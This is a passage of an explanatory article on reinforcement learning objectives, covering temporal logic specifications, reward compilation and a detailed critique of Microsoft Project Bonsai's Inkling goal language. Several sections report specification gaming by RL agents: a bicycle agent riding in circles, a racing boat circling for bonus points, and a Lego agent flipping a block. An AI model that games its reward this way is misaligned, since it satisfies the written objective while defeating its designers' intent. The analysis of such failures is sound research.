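# Specification Languages for Reinforcement Learning Objectives and the Risk of Misrepresenting the Reward

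## What it means to give a learning agent an objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what has changed and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings the highest total reward. Somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward, and according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), even specialists commonly arrive at it by trial and error. With a specification language, a person instead writes a goal, a logical formula or a sentence of English, and software derives the reward from it.

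In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked non-experts to write objectives for several small tasks. In one, a robot picks up a suitcase in one part of a workspace and drops it off in another. The example here adds a wet floor that the robot should stay off. The robot has the suitcase after three steps. The straight route to the drop-off takes four more, the second of which lands on a wet tile, and the only dry route takes six. A full run therefore takes seven steps by the wet route or nine by the dry one, and the robot's owner wants the dry one.

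### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and whether it holds the suitcase. An *action* is something the robot can choose to do, such as moving one tile or releasing its grip. Transition probabilities give the likelihood of each next state. They depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters. The *reward function* gives a number for each step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in every state.

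The learner does not know the transition probabilities in advance. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) models the learner's access to the world as a simulator with two commands, one that returns the robot to the start and one that carries out an action and produces the next state.

What the agent maximises is the *return*, a sum of future rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives it as

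$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. A low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. A factor of 1 counts all rewards equally, which works for tasks that end but can make the sum infinite for tasks that do not. Because chance affects what happens, the agent maximises the *expected* return, the average over everything that might follow, and a policy with the highest expected return is *optimal*.

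The discount factor alone can determine what the robot learns. Suppose delivery brings a reward of 1, every other step brings 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The seven-step run through the wet has a return of $0.9^6$, about 0.53, which beats the nine-step dry run's $0.9^8$, about 0.43. A penalty of 0.1 for the wet tile does not change this order (0.47 against 0.43), but a penalty of 0.2 reverses it (0.40 against 0.43). If a closed door then lengthens the dry run to fifteen steps, its return drops to 0.23, and a robot with the same penalty of 0.2 goes back to the wet run. This sensitivity is the central complaint of Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. They argue that reward values that produce the right behaviour in one environment often need changing in the next.

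The practice of using rewards to specify objectives rests on Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which is that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed that it holds only for preferences that meet certain conditions. Sutton and Barto advise in their chapter that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. In their chess example, an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them but lose the game.

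### Why designers add intermediate rewards

A reward of 1 on delivery and 0 everywhere else is *sparse*. It follows the textbook advice exactly, and it can be very hard to learn from. Q-learning, a common algorithm, shows why. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the return that follows, and after every step it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

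Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the new state and $\alpha$ the size of the adjustment. If the table starts at zero, it stays at zero as long as every reward is zero. The robot wanders at random, and the table doesn't change until the robot happens to pick up the suitcase and carry it to the desk.

How much this matters depends on how often the agent succeeds by luck or prior skill. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests a model that solves puzzles by generating video and is rewarded only for success. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, a thousand training steps raised the success rate to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

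The standard remedy is *reward shaping*, in which the designer adds rewards along the way, such as for gripping the suitcase or moving towards the desk. Even without these additions, rewards that lead to the same best behaviour can differ in how fast the agent learns it. Sowerby (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, found that agents learn faster from a penalty for each step than from a reward at the goal.

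Shaping can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for a delivery, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the desk, with no discounting. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a robot that shuttles back and forth gains 1 point per round trip and, given enough time, earns more than it could by delivering. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met this problem in 1998 with an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not punish retreat, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a later case in which a racing boat circled to collect bonus points.

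Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when shaping is safe. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any run, these additions cancel in pairs. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only a term for the starting state remains. No policy can influence that term, so the optimal policies don't change. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, applies this fix to a toy version of the bicycle example: each place closer to the goal has a potential 3 higher, so a step back loses the 3 that a step forward gained, and circling no longer adds reward. Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some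 environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment.

### Stating a task in temporal logic

Rewards attach to single steps, but much of what people want concerns a whole run, such as staying dry throughout or fetching before delivering. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, expresses such conditions directly. Its formulas are built from yes-or-no labels (here *wet*, *holding*, *dropped* and *delivered*) that a labelling function attaches to each state. Bacchiani (2026) points out in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* that a formula is connected to the environment only through these labels. A formula about *wet* is therefore about whatever the floor sensor registers as wet.

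Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL has four main operators for time.

| Operator | Symbols | True when | Suitcase example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | □ or G | the condition holds now and at every later step | □¬wet: the robot never touches the wet floor |
| Eventually | ◇ or F | the condition holds now or at some later step | ◇delivered: the suitcase arrives sooner or later |
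| Next | ○ or X | the condition holds one step later | □(dropped → ○holding): one step after any drop, the robot has the suitcase again |
| Until | U | the first condition holds up to the moment the second comes true, and the second does come true | ¬wet U delivered: the robot stays dry until it has delivered |

Operators can be combined, as in ◇(holding ∧ ◇delivered), which requires the robot to hold the suitcase at some point and to have it delivered then or afterwards. The formula □¬wet ∧ ◇delivered forbids the wet floor permanently, whereas ¬wet U delivered allows the robot to cross it once the suitcase has been delivered. A robot that never holds the suitcase satisfies □(holding → ◇delivered), even though the formula seems to require delivery, because an "if … then" condition holds whenever its "if" part is false. Logicians call this satisfying a formula *vacuously*.

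LTL in its original form describes infinite runs, as *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) explains. Training usually uses episodes that end, and a variant called LTLf covers these finite runs. Its definition must specify what "next" means at the last step, when there is no next step. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a *strong* next, which is false at the end of a run, from a *weak* next, which is true there. If the robot drops the suitcase on the last step, □(dropped → ○holding) is false with the strong operator and true with the weak one.

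The other operators are written the same way for finite runs, but their effect changes. ◇delivered sets no time limit on an infinite run, but in a twenty-step episode it requires delivery within twenty steps. Over an infinite run, □◇docked requires the robot to keep returning to its charging dock forever, while ◇□docked requires it to reach the dock at some point and stay. On a finite run, □◇docked requires ◇docked to hold at every step, including the last, where no later step remains, so it is true exactly when the robot ends the episode docked. ◇□docked reduces to the same condition. An author who has endless operation in mind but trains on episodes therefore can't use these two formulas to distinguish returning repeatedly from staying.

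### From intention to policy

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, separate three levels of any machine-learning objective: what the designer wants, the proxy that the designer builds into the system, and what the system then does. In their example the designer wants a robot to move a mug in good time without breaking anything; the proxy might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. A specification language splits the proxy in two, which gives a chain of four links:

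1. *Intention*: the owner wants the suitcase at the desk and no wet wheels on the way.
2. *Specification*: the owner writes ¬wet U delivered.
3. *Compiled reward*: software turns the formula into numbers.
4. *Learned policy*: training on those numbers produces a rule for acting.

Littman and colleagues compare reinforcement learning to running a computer program, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program, and the policy as the output. In this analogy, a specification is source code in a higher-level language, and the software that produces the reward is its compiler.

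For a logical formula the compiler usually works as Alur and colleagues describe. It translates the formula into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that records how far the task has progressed. It pairs the automaton's state with the environment's, attaches rewards to the moves of the combined system, and passes the result to an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning. For ¬wet U delivered, three automaton states are enough: in progress, succeeded and failed. A wet step before delivery moves the automaton to "failed", where it stays, and a later delivery then earns nothing. With a reward of 1 for reaching "succeeded", the seven-step run is worth 0 and the dry run wins with the door open or closed, without any penalty to tune. (Designers also use formulas with no reward attached: Bacchiani lists final tests of a trained policy and monitors that block forbidden actions.)

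A reward compiled from a specification can be wrong in two ways. The specification may not match what its author wants, or the compiled reward may not rank behaviours as the specification does. For example, two robots might both arrive with wet wheels. The first robot's owner wrote ◇delivered and forgot to mention the wet floor, and the software compiled that formula correctly. The second owner wrote ¬wet U delivered, which is exactly what was meant, but a cruder compiler turned it into a reward of 1 for delivery and a penalty of 0.1 for the wet tile, which makes the wet run best. The two failures look identical to an observer, but the first owner needs to correct the specification, while the second needs a better compiler.

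The two questions also call for different evidence. Whether a specification matches an intention depends on what is in somebody's head, so an answer has to come from studying people or from showing them behaviour and asking. Whether a compiled reward matches a specification is a mathematical matter, and Alur and colleagues give a precise test. A translation from a specification $\phi$ to a new objective $\phi'$ *preserves optimality* if every policy that is optimal for $\phi'$ is also optimal for $\phi$, whatever the transition probabilities:

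$$\Pi_{opt}(\mathcal{M}, \phi') \subseteq \Pi_{opt}(\mathcal{M}, \phi)$$

Here $\Pi_{opt}(\mathcal{M}, \phi)$ is the set of optimal policies in the environment $\mathcal{M}$. The proviso about probabilities is needed because the compiler has no access to them. The penalty of 0.2 fails the test because it works when the door is open but not when it is closed. Even a translation that passes may not be *faithful* in the full sense of ranking all behaviours as the specification does. The test covers only optimal policies, and training often ends with a policy that is good but not optimal.

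Learning can fail even when the reward faithfully represents the objective. For example, if a robot receives a sparse reward only for reaching the desk and never gets there by chance, it will learn nothing useful.

### Kinds of error

Rani and colleagues formally define the ways an objective can go wrong in deterministic environments, relative to one target run. An objective is correct if the target run is among the best runs under it, and *misspecified* if it is not. It is *underspecified* if other runs are just as good under it. It is *overspecified* if it singles out the target run but a shorter objective would do the same. Length is the number of facts in a goal or of non-zero entries in a reward table. With the nine-step dry run as the target and the door open, four rewards for the suitcase task are classified as follows.

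| Reward | Best behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on delivery, $\gamma = 0.9$ | the seven-step wet run | misspecified |
| 1 on delivery, $\gamma = 1$ | any run that delivers, fast or slow, wet or dry | underspecified |
| 1 on delivery, −0.2 on the wet tile, $\gamma = 0.9$ | the nine-step dry run | correct |
| the same, and −0.2 in a storeroom far from either route | the nine-step dry run | overspecified |

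The second row resembles an exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter, in which a designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The robot never gets any faster because every escape earns the same return, however long it takes.

Underspecification and overspecification have unequal consequences. Rani and colleagues note that underspecification can lead to unexpected behaviour, and they suggest that overspecification may keep a system from finding creative solutions. Their formal definition makes overspecification look milder than that, because the longer objective and the shorter one pick out the same run. The storeroom penalty has no effect as long as the map stays the same, but it starts to matter if the map changes so that the only dry route leads through the storeroom.

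*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the objective as written but not as its author intended. Krakovna and colleagues trace it to misspecification and Rani and colleagues to underspecification, and either flaw can produce it. When the objective is misspecified, better training makes the unintended behaviour more likely, because that behaviour is the optimum. When it is underspecified, the intended and unintended behaviours score equally well, and the agent may settle on whichever is easier to find. Krakovna and colleagues describe a Lego-stacking experiment that looks closer to underspecification. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the red block and flipping it over raise that face by roughly the same amount, and the agent flipped it.

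## How a near-natural goal language is turned into a reward

Project Bonsai was a Microsoft service for training controllers of industrial machinery by reinforcement learning. Microsoft bought the start-up Bonsai in 2018 and launched the service on its Azure cloud platform in May 2020, according to Microsoft's *AnyLogic and Project Bonsai help companies teach machines to solve real-world business*. When Microsoft opened the public preview, it offered the service to subject matter experts without an AI background, and it repeated the offer in a feature list to engineers who knew no data science (Microsoft, 2021). Such an engineer can state what a chemical reactor should do but may not know how to write a reward function that makes a learner do it.

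To spare engineers that work, Bonsai's programming language, Inkling, included a small set of commands called Inkling Goal Specification. In *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (2021), Zhao and Campos, who both worked at Microsoft, explain how software turned those commands into rewards. They call the language "near-natural" and hold that users should need to know only what they want, not how to make an agent achieve it. They published nearly every stage between the engineer's words and the reward: the English meaning of each command, the logical formula behind it, the automaton, the reward algorithm and most of the constants. Readers can therefore check each stage against the next, and the stages do not fully agree.

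### Five commands and their formulas

Take a tank whose level should be between 40 and 60 percent and whose contents must not get hotter than 80 °C. In Inkling, the engineer would write something like this:

```
goal (s: SimState) {
    drive Level: s.level in Goal.Range(40, 60)
    avoid Overheating: s.temperature in Goal.RangeAbove(80)
}
```

Each line has a command, a name the engineer makes up, a quantity to measure, and a range with one or two bounds. The engineer gives no weights or penalties, and the code doesn't specify how much one degree matters compared with one percent of level.

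The software first translates the goals into ETLTL (Extended Truncated Linear Temporal Logic). ETLTL extends TLTL, a logic for finite runs that robotics researchers had already used to produce rewards. Zhao and Campos added one operator, $G_k$, which requires a condition to hold for $k$ steps. Usually $k$ is the number of steps left in the episode, so the condition must hold until the episode ends.

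| Command | Meaning in English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| reach | get into the range as quickly as possible | F(value in range) |
| drive | get into the range as quickly as possible and stay there as much as possible | $G_k$(F(value in range)) |
| avoid | keep out of the range | $G_k$(¬(value in range)) |
| minimize | push the value as low as possible | $G_k$(F(minimize value below bound)) |
| maximize | push the value as high as possible | $G_k$(F(maximize value above bound)) |

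Zhao and Campos also planned the connectives "and", "or", "then" and "until". For example, "A then B" becomes F(A ∧ X(F(B))), which requires A at some step and B at a later one. In the version they describe, the engineer just lists the goals, and an episode succeeds only if it meets every goal. The tank's two lines therefore translate to $G_k$(F(level in 40–60)) ∧ $G_k$(¬(temperature above 80)).

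The formulas already leave out part of the English meaning. F(value in range) is true whether the value enters the range at the second step or the last, so the formula for reach does not express "as quickly as possible". In the formula for minimize, the word "minimize" is an instruction to an optimiser, and only "below bound" can be true or false. Any preference for reaching the range sooner or making the value smaller must therefore be added through the reward.

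### Measuring how far a goal is from failing

A reward for truth alone would be sparse. Zhao and Campos use *robustness* instead, a number that is positive when a formula holds and negative when it fails. If a formula holds with robustness $r$, no disturbance smaller than $r$ can make it fail. The rules for simple conditions and their combinations are short:

$$\rho(x<c)=c-x \qquad\qquad \rho(x>c)=x-c$$

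$$\rho(\phi\wedge\psi)=\min(\rho_\phi,\rho_\psi) \qquad \rho(\phi\vee\psi)=\max(\rho_\phi,\rho_\psi) \qquad \rho(\neg\phi)=-\rho_\phi$$

When the tank's contents are at 72 °C, the condition "temperature above 80" has a robustness of 72 − 80 = −8. The avoid goal negates this condition, which changes the sign, so the goal scores 8. The contents can warm by anything less than 8 degrees without violating the goal.

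For a range with two bounds, Zhao and Campos measure the distance to the centre:

$$\rho(x \to A) = \lVert x - A_{center} \rVert$$

The printed formula can't serve as a reward. Its value is 0 when the tank's level is 50 and 40 when the level is 10, so an agent that maximised it would drain or flood the tank. For an avoid goal with two bounds, "not" would make the same expression reward the agent for moving towards the middle of the forbidden range. The trained controllers did reach their targets, so the software presumably used the opposite sign, which makes the formula for the tank's level $-|x-50|$.

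Reversing the sign leaves a smaller problem. The result is never above zero, so a level of 41 would score −9, as though the goal had failed, although 41 is inside the range. Adding half the width of the range repairs this:

$$\rho_{level} = 10 - |x-50|$$

The score is now 1 at a level of 41, 10 at 50 and −10 at 30. It also fits the definition, because a level of 41 stays in the range if it drops by less than 1. Zhao and Campos do not give this version, but their remark that an agent collects positive rewards while the goal holds is true only with a score like this one.

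With or without the added constant, the reward is highest at the centre of the range. Levels of 41 and 50 both fully satisfy the engineer's goal, `Goal.Range(40, 60)`, but the compiled reward is much higher at 50. This is often harmless or even welcome, because a level in the middle of the range leaves more room for disturbances. But some tanks are buffers, and their operators want the level to float within the range to absorb surges in the inflow. Rewarding the controller for holding the level at exactly 50 works against that purpose.

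### What the automaton adds

The rules above score a single moment, but "always" and "eventually" apply to a whole run. Signal temporal logic, a well-known alternative, has a robustness score for whole runs, but Zhao and Campos rejected it as a source of rewards because it is available only after the run ends and depends on the history as well as the present state. They use an automaton to track the history instead.

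For the tank, three automaton states are enough. The automaton starts in "level out of range", moves to "level in range" when the level is right, and can move back again. From either state it moves to "overheated" if the temperature exceeds 80 °C. "Level in range" is the *accepting* state, the one in which the automaton must end for the run to count as a success. "Overheated" is a *trap*, a state with no way out. Every transition carries a condition, and the robustness of these conditions supplies the reward:

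1. If a condition for leaving the current state comes true, the automaton moves and the agent receives the robustness of that condition.
2. If none does, the agent receives the highest robustness among the conditions for leaving, which measures how close the nearest one is to coming true.
3. In an accepting state that still has a way out, the agent receives the robustness of the condition for staying.

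The third rule is the main novelty. In an automaton that Xiao Li and colleagues had designed for robot manipulation, a run ended as soon as it reached the accepting state. That works for a robot that has put down its ball, but not for a factory that should keep cutting costs after it has met its target. Zhao and Campos call their version a semi-finite state predicate automaton (SFSPA). Its episodes continue until the time limit unless the automaton enters a trap or an accepting state that it can't leave.

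The published pseudocode does not quite match this description. It adds a robustness value twice in every step, whereas the text describes a single step reward. It also takes the maximum over all outgoing transitions, which for the tank include the one to "overheated". With the level at 30, the temperature condition may well be closer to being met than the level condition, and the agent would then earn more by heating the contents towards 80 °C. The software may have left such transitions out, but anyone reimplementing the pseudocode line by line would have to notice the problem to avoid it.

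Zhao and Campos prove that every ETLTL formula has an automaton of this kind that accepts the runs satisfying it. They do not prove that the policy with the highest total reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula, which is roughly what the optimality test of Alur and colleagues requires.

### The constants behind the reward

Zhao and Campos describe four further adjustments in an appendix, none of which the engineer sees in the goal code. They present these adjustments as lessons from practice and do not publish runs that compare the alternatives.

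The software first *scales* the robustness, because levels and temperatures have different units. It samples values of each variable from the environment and divides the robustness by the difference between the largest and smallest values. If the sampled levels run from 0 to 100 and the temperatures from 20 to 100, the divisors are 100 and 80.

Then the software makes the *slope* inside the target range twice as steep as outside, to give the agent more reason to enter. Zhao and Campos do not print the resulting formula. If the score is zero at the edges of the range, the tank's level scores become

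$$\hat\rho_{level} = \begin{cases} 2\,(10-|x-50|)/100 & \text{inside 40–60} \\ (10-|x-50|)/100 & \text{outside} \end{cases}$$

A level of 41 now earns a reward of 0.02 and a level of 50 earns 0.20, even though the specification treats the two states alike.

The *cap* keeps every step reward between −2 and 2. Zhao and Campos introduced it because an agent that expects very large negative rewards may prefer to end the episode early. For the tank as sampled above, the level score never goes below −0.4, so the cap has no effect. If the samples had included only levels between 45 and 55, however, the divisor would be 10, and the uncapped score would be −2 at a level of 20 and −4 in an empty tank. With the cap, every level from 0 to 20 gets the same −2, so the agent receives no signal that filling the tank from 5 to 15 is progress.

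Finally, there is a *terminal reward* for episodes that end early. With $T$ steps in a full episode and $t$ steps taken, it is

$$\pm\, 2\,(T-t)$$

with a plus sign for success and a minus sign for a trap. The factor is the same 2 as in the cap, so ending in a trap costs as much as the worst possible reward on every remaining step. Without discounting, an agent therefore never gains by failing early to escape a bad episode. Success pays as much as the best possible reward on every remaining step, so finishing early never costs anything either.

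CAPE Software's *Simple Tank VP Link model*, a sample project for Bonsai, limits episodes to 75 steps. At that length, achieving a reach goal at step 15 gives a terminal reward of 120, and achieving it at step 60 gives 30. The reward thus restores "as quickly as possible", which the formula left out. The same rule has a stranger effect on the avoid goal. Overheating at step 15 brings a penalty of 120 and overheating at step 70 a penalty of 10, though "avoid" doesn't imply that a late accident is more acceptable than an early one.

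The terminal reward also determines how much safety matters relative to performance. With 60 steps left, perfect level control can add at most 60 × 0.20 = 12 to the reward, and a 10% chance of overheating carries an expected penalty of 12. No engineer chose this ratio, though many would be happy with it or want a harsher one.

### Only the worst goal counts

"And" becomes a minimum, so the tank's reward at each step is the lower of its two scores. The temperature score is $(80-\text{temperature})/80$. Its slope is not doubled because an avoid goal has no target range.

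| Level | Temperature | Level score | Temperature score | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 °C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 72 °C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 46 | 72 °C | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 41 | 72 °C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 41 | 60 °C | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 72 °C | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 79 °C | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

At 72 °C, raising the level from 46 to 50 does not change the step reward, because the temperature goal is the less satisfied of the two. At a level of 41, cooling from 72 to 60 °C does not change it either. The last two rows are more worrying, because at a level of 30 the contents can heat up from 72 to 79 °C without changing the step reward. The terminal penalty applies only once the temperature has passed 80 °C, so an agent has to learn to avoid overheating from crashes or its own predictions of them. With a graded reward, it could have learned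 this as the temperature rose.

Zhao and Campos acknowledge that the minimum masks other subgoals and that the least robust subgoal limits the robustness of the whole system. They planned to try smoother formulas that other researchers had proposed. However, the minimum does prevent an excellent score for level from making up for a dangerous temperature, which could happen if the scores were added.

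Scaling and the minimum together can change which behaviour the agent learns, in a way the engineer could hardly foresee. Suppose the controller can satisfy both goals by holding the tank either at level 50 and 76 °C or at level 44 and 70 °C. With the divisors above, the first option earns 0.05 per step and the second earns 0.08, so the agent should learn to run the tank cooler and emptier. If the software had sampled only temperatures between 60 and 84 °C, the divisor for temperature would drop from 80 to 24, and the hotter option would earn 0.17 while the cooler one still earned 0.08. The agent should then learn the opposite behaviour from the same two lines of Inkling, compiled for the same tank.

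### A formula weaker than its English meaning

The problem with the command drive arises earlier, in the logic. Like the formula for the charging dock, its formula has the form "always eventually", which on a finite run constrains only the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. If $k$ covers the rest of the episode, the drive formula therefore holds whenever the level is in range at the final step, whatever happened before, which is a much weaker demand than "stay in range as much as possible". Zhao and Campos likewise accept a run if the automaton is in the accepting state when the episode ends.

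Two runs of 75 steps illustrate the gap. In one, the level is at 38 for five steps, then at 42 for 69 steps, and slips to 39 on the last. In the other, it stays at 38 for 74 steps and reaches 41 on the last. (The temperature is low throughout and can be ignored.)

| | In range for | Drive formula | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good control, late slip | 69 of 75 steps | false | 2.65 |
| Poor control, lucky finish | 1 of 75 steps | true | −1.46 |

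Any engineer who asked for drive would prefer the well-controlled run. The compiled reward also ranks that run higher, because it adds up a score for every step, while the formula ranks the runs in the wrong order. In this case, the reward is closer to the engineer's intention because it departs from the logic.

That is fortunate for Bonsai's users, but it undermines one argument for having a formal logic in the middle of the pipeline. A formula with an exact meaning is supposed to be the standard for judging a reward. If the formula doesn't mean what the command means, a proof that a reward is faithful to the formula doesn't show that the reward is faithful to the command. Minimize and maximize have the same defect, since a production cost that is below its bound only on the last step also satisfies their formula.

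No small correction to the formula would fix this. If the level had to be in range at every step, any run that starts out of range would fail. "Eventually always in range" also depends only on the last step. A deadline would work (in range from step 20 onwards, say), but the engineer would have to supply it. Even then, a true-or-false formula would not capture "as much as possible", which is a matter of degree.

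### Five applications

Zhao and Campos applied the method to five problems and plotted results for four of them.

- *Ball balancing.* Moab, a small Microsoft robot, tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle. With a drive goal for the centre and an avoid goal for the edge, the controller learned to bring the ball into a region 5 millimetres in radius, on a plate with a radius of 112.5 millimetres.
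- *Tank filling.* The controller brought the level to a set point without overflow.
- *Factory logistics.* It kept the cost per product below a preset maximum without exceeding the available resources.
- *A chemical reactor.* The reaction produces heat and can run away. The controller brought the concentration close to its reference value while keeping the temperature under the limit.
- *Drone control.* Zhao and Campos list this among the applications but give no result for it.

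Two more experiments tested whether agents keep improving after meeting a goal, which was the purpose of the new automaton. Zhao and Campos gave the ball-balancing agent the goal of minimising the ball's distance from the centre, with a bound of 11.25 millimetres. The agent fully met the goal after 90,000 interactions with the environment, and the distance continued to shrink. In the reactor, the bound on the concentration error was 0.25, and the error eventually fell to 0.08.

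These results are decent evidence that the compiled rewards can train controllers across tasks that have little in common. They do not show that the rewards are better than handwritten ones, because the experiments include no handwritten reward for comparison. The experiments also do not test the interactions in the tank example, where two goals compete and the outcome depends on scaling.

The claim about ease of use has less support. According to the abstract, the experiments show "great ease of use", but they involved no users. Zhao and Campos did not measure how long engineers took to write goals or check whether those goals matched what the engineers wanted. Five short commands look easier to write than a reward function, and they may well be, but only a user study could show whether people write them correctly.

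In one industry example from Microsoft's publicity, the Thai company SCG used Bonsai to design a chemical manufacturing process. According to Microsoft, this took a week, while the same work could take experienced engineers several months. But an SCG engineer said that the company's team had done the coding itself, and a Microsoft specialist worked closely with them. The announcement gives no details of how they specified the objective, so the example illustrates the platform but provides little evidence about the goal language.

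### Metrics from the same source as the reward

Bonsai also used the goals to report on trained policies. A total reward of 2.65 is meaningless to an engineer who doesn't know what totals are typical or possible. With goals, the software can report how often a policy succeeds, how far it falls short and which goal it fails to meet. For the well-controlled tank run, the engineer would learn that the level was in range for 92% of the steps. Zhao and Campos argue that this feedback makes it easier to improve the training and adjust the goals.

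Some of the metrics are better than others. The headline figure is the goal satisfaction rate, a number from 0 to 1 with a different formula for each command. For drive it is

$$1 - \frac{\text{steps outside the range} \times \text{scaled distance}}{\text{total steps}}$$

where the scaled distance is the distance to the range divided by the largest distance in the data so far. Consider the tank that sat at 38 for 74 of its 75 steps. It was 2 points below the range, and if the largest distance on record is 40, the scaled distance is 0.05. The goal satisfaction rate is then about 0.95. An engineer who looked only at that number would think the controller nearly perfect, while the share of steps in range, which Bonsai also reported, was just over 1%.

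For an avoid goal, the rate is the number of safe steps divided by the maximum episode length, so a tank that overheats after 60 of 75 steps still scores 0.8. The overall rate is the average across goals, so a good tank level can make up for overheating in the reported rate, but not in the reward.

Even perfect metrics of this kind would measure only whether a policy does what the engineer wrote, because the software derives them from the goals. If the engineer wrote the wrong goals, a policy can score 100% and still do the wrong thing. According to Microsoft's *Project Moab Demo Talk Track*, a script for demonstrations, training ran until goal satisfaction reached 100% or stopped improving. An omission in the goals would therefore have affected the reward, the report and the decision to stop training, and none of them could have revealed it.

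Bonsai's sample projects contain omissions of this sort. The task in CAPE Software's project is to hold a tank's level at any set point between 5% and 95% "without overflowing the tank or letting it get empty". The Inkling code has a drive goal for the set point and an avoid goal for overflow, but no goal for emptiness. This hardly matters for most set points, since a controller that keeps the level at 50% won't empty the tank. It matters near 5%, but the code also omits that part of the range, training only on set points from 20% to 80%. An assessment over the same set points would show full success on a narrower task than the one described.

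*Moab Ball Balance Sample Bonsai Brain* (Alexander), a project sheet for a ball-balancing robot, lists lower energy consumption and less motor wear among the benefits of better balancing. The two goals concern only the ball's position, so a controller that held the ball at the centre by constantly twitching the plate would satisfy both while wearing out the motors. The plain-English version of the task also says to keep the ball away from the edge, and the avoid goal sets that limit at 80% of the plate's radius. Someone had to choose that figure, and the metrics do not test whether it is the right one.

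The sheets do include checks from outside the goal language. Alexander names settling time, the time the ball takes to reach the centre and stay there, as the measure of performance, and plans a comparison with a conventional controller. Feirstien, in *Chemical Process Optimization Sample Bonsai Brain*, does the same for the reactor, with root-mean-square error in concentration as the measure and tests at three levels of sensor noise. These measures can show that a controller meets its goals but is still worse than the one it would replace. Like the goals, they cover only what somebody thought to measure. Feirstien lists lower cooling costs as a benefit of the project, but neither the goals nor the success criteria include them.

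### The end of the platform

Zhao and Campos reported in 2021 that the language was running on the Bonsai platform. In February 2023, *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team* (Mackie, 2023) relayed a report that Microsoft had cut an industrial team known internally as Project Bonsai. Microsoft shut the service down that October, according to *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* (Greener, 2023). Greener links the closure to Microsoft's growing interest in OpenAI's technology, so it is weak evidence of whether the goal language worked.

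Bonsai's users had to find other tools. In the support thread *Exporting Bonsai Simulator Package with Express License*, Jordan Johnson of the simulation company FlexSim recommended Python's reinforcement learning libraries, explaining that Microsoft had no plan to replace Bonsai. Engineers using those libraries normally write the reward function themselves.

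## Task languages built on temporal logic and automata

University researchers were building languages for this purpose before Microsoft launched Bonsai, and they have continued since it closed. Most of these languages express the task in temporal logic, as an automaton, or as a formula that software translates into an automaton. The easiest way to compare them is to write the same task in each: fetch the suitcase, then deliver it, and never touch the wet floor. In plain LTL that is

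$$\Box\neg wet \,\wedge\, \Diamond(holding \wedge \Diamond delivered)$$

The map has not changed. The robot has the suitcase at step 3. It can deliver at step 7 if it crosses a wet tile at step 5, or at step 9 if it stays dry.

The task is awkward to express with an ordinary reward function because success depends on the past. Suppose the state records only position and load. Two robots beside the desk, each holding a suitcase, are then in the same state even if one has wet wheels and the other has dry ones, so they must receive the same reward for the last move. A penalty on the wet tile can compensate for this, but its correct size depends on the map.

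### Reward machines and the paired state

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, add the missing memory with an automaton that outputs a reward at every step. The user draws this automaton, or software translates it from a formula. In their running example a robot fetches coffee and brings it to an office without stepping on the decorations, which has the same structure as the suitcase task. The suitcase machine needs four rules:

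| Machine state | Condition | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not fetched | wet | failed | 0 |
| not fetched | holding, not wet | carrying | 0 |
| carrying | wet | failed | 0 |
| carrying | delivered, not wet | done | 1 |

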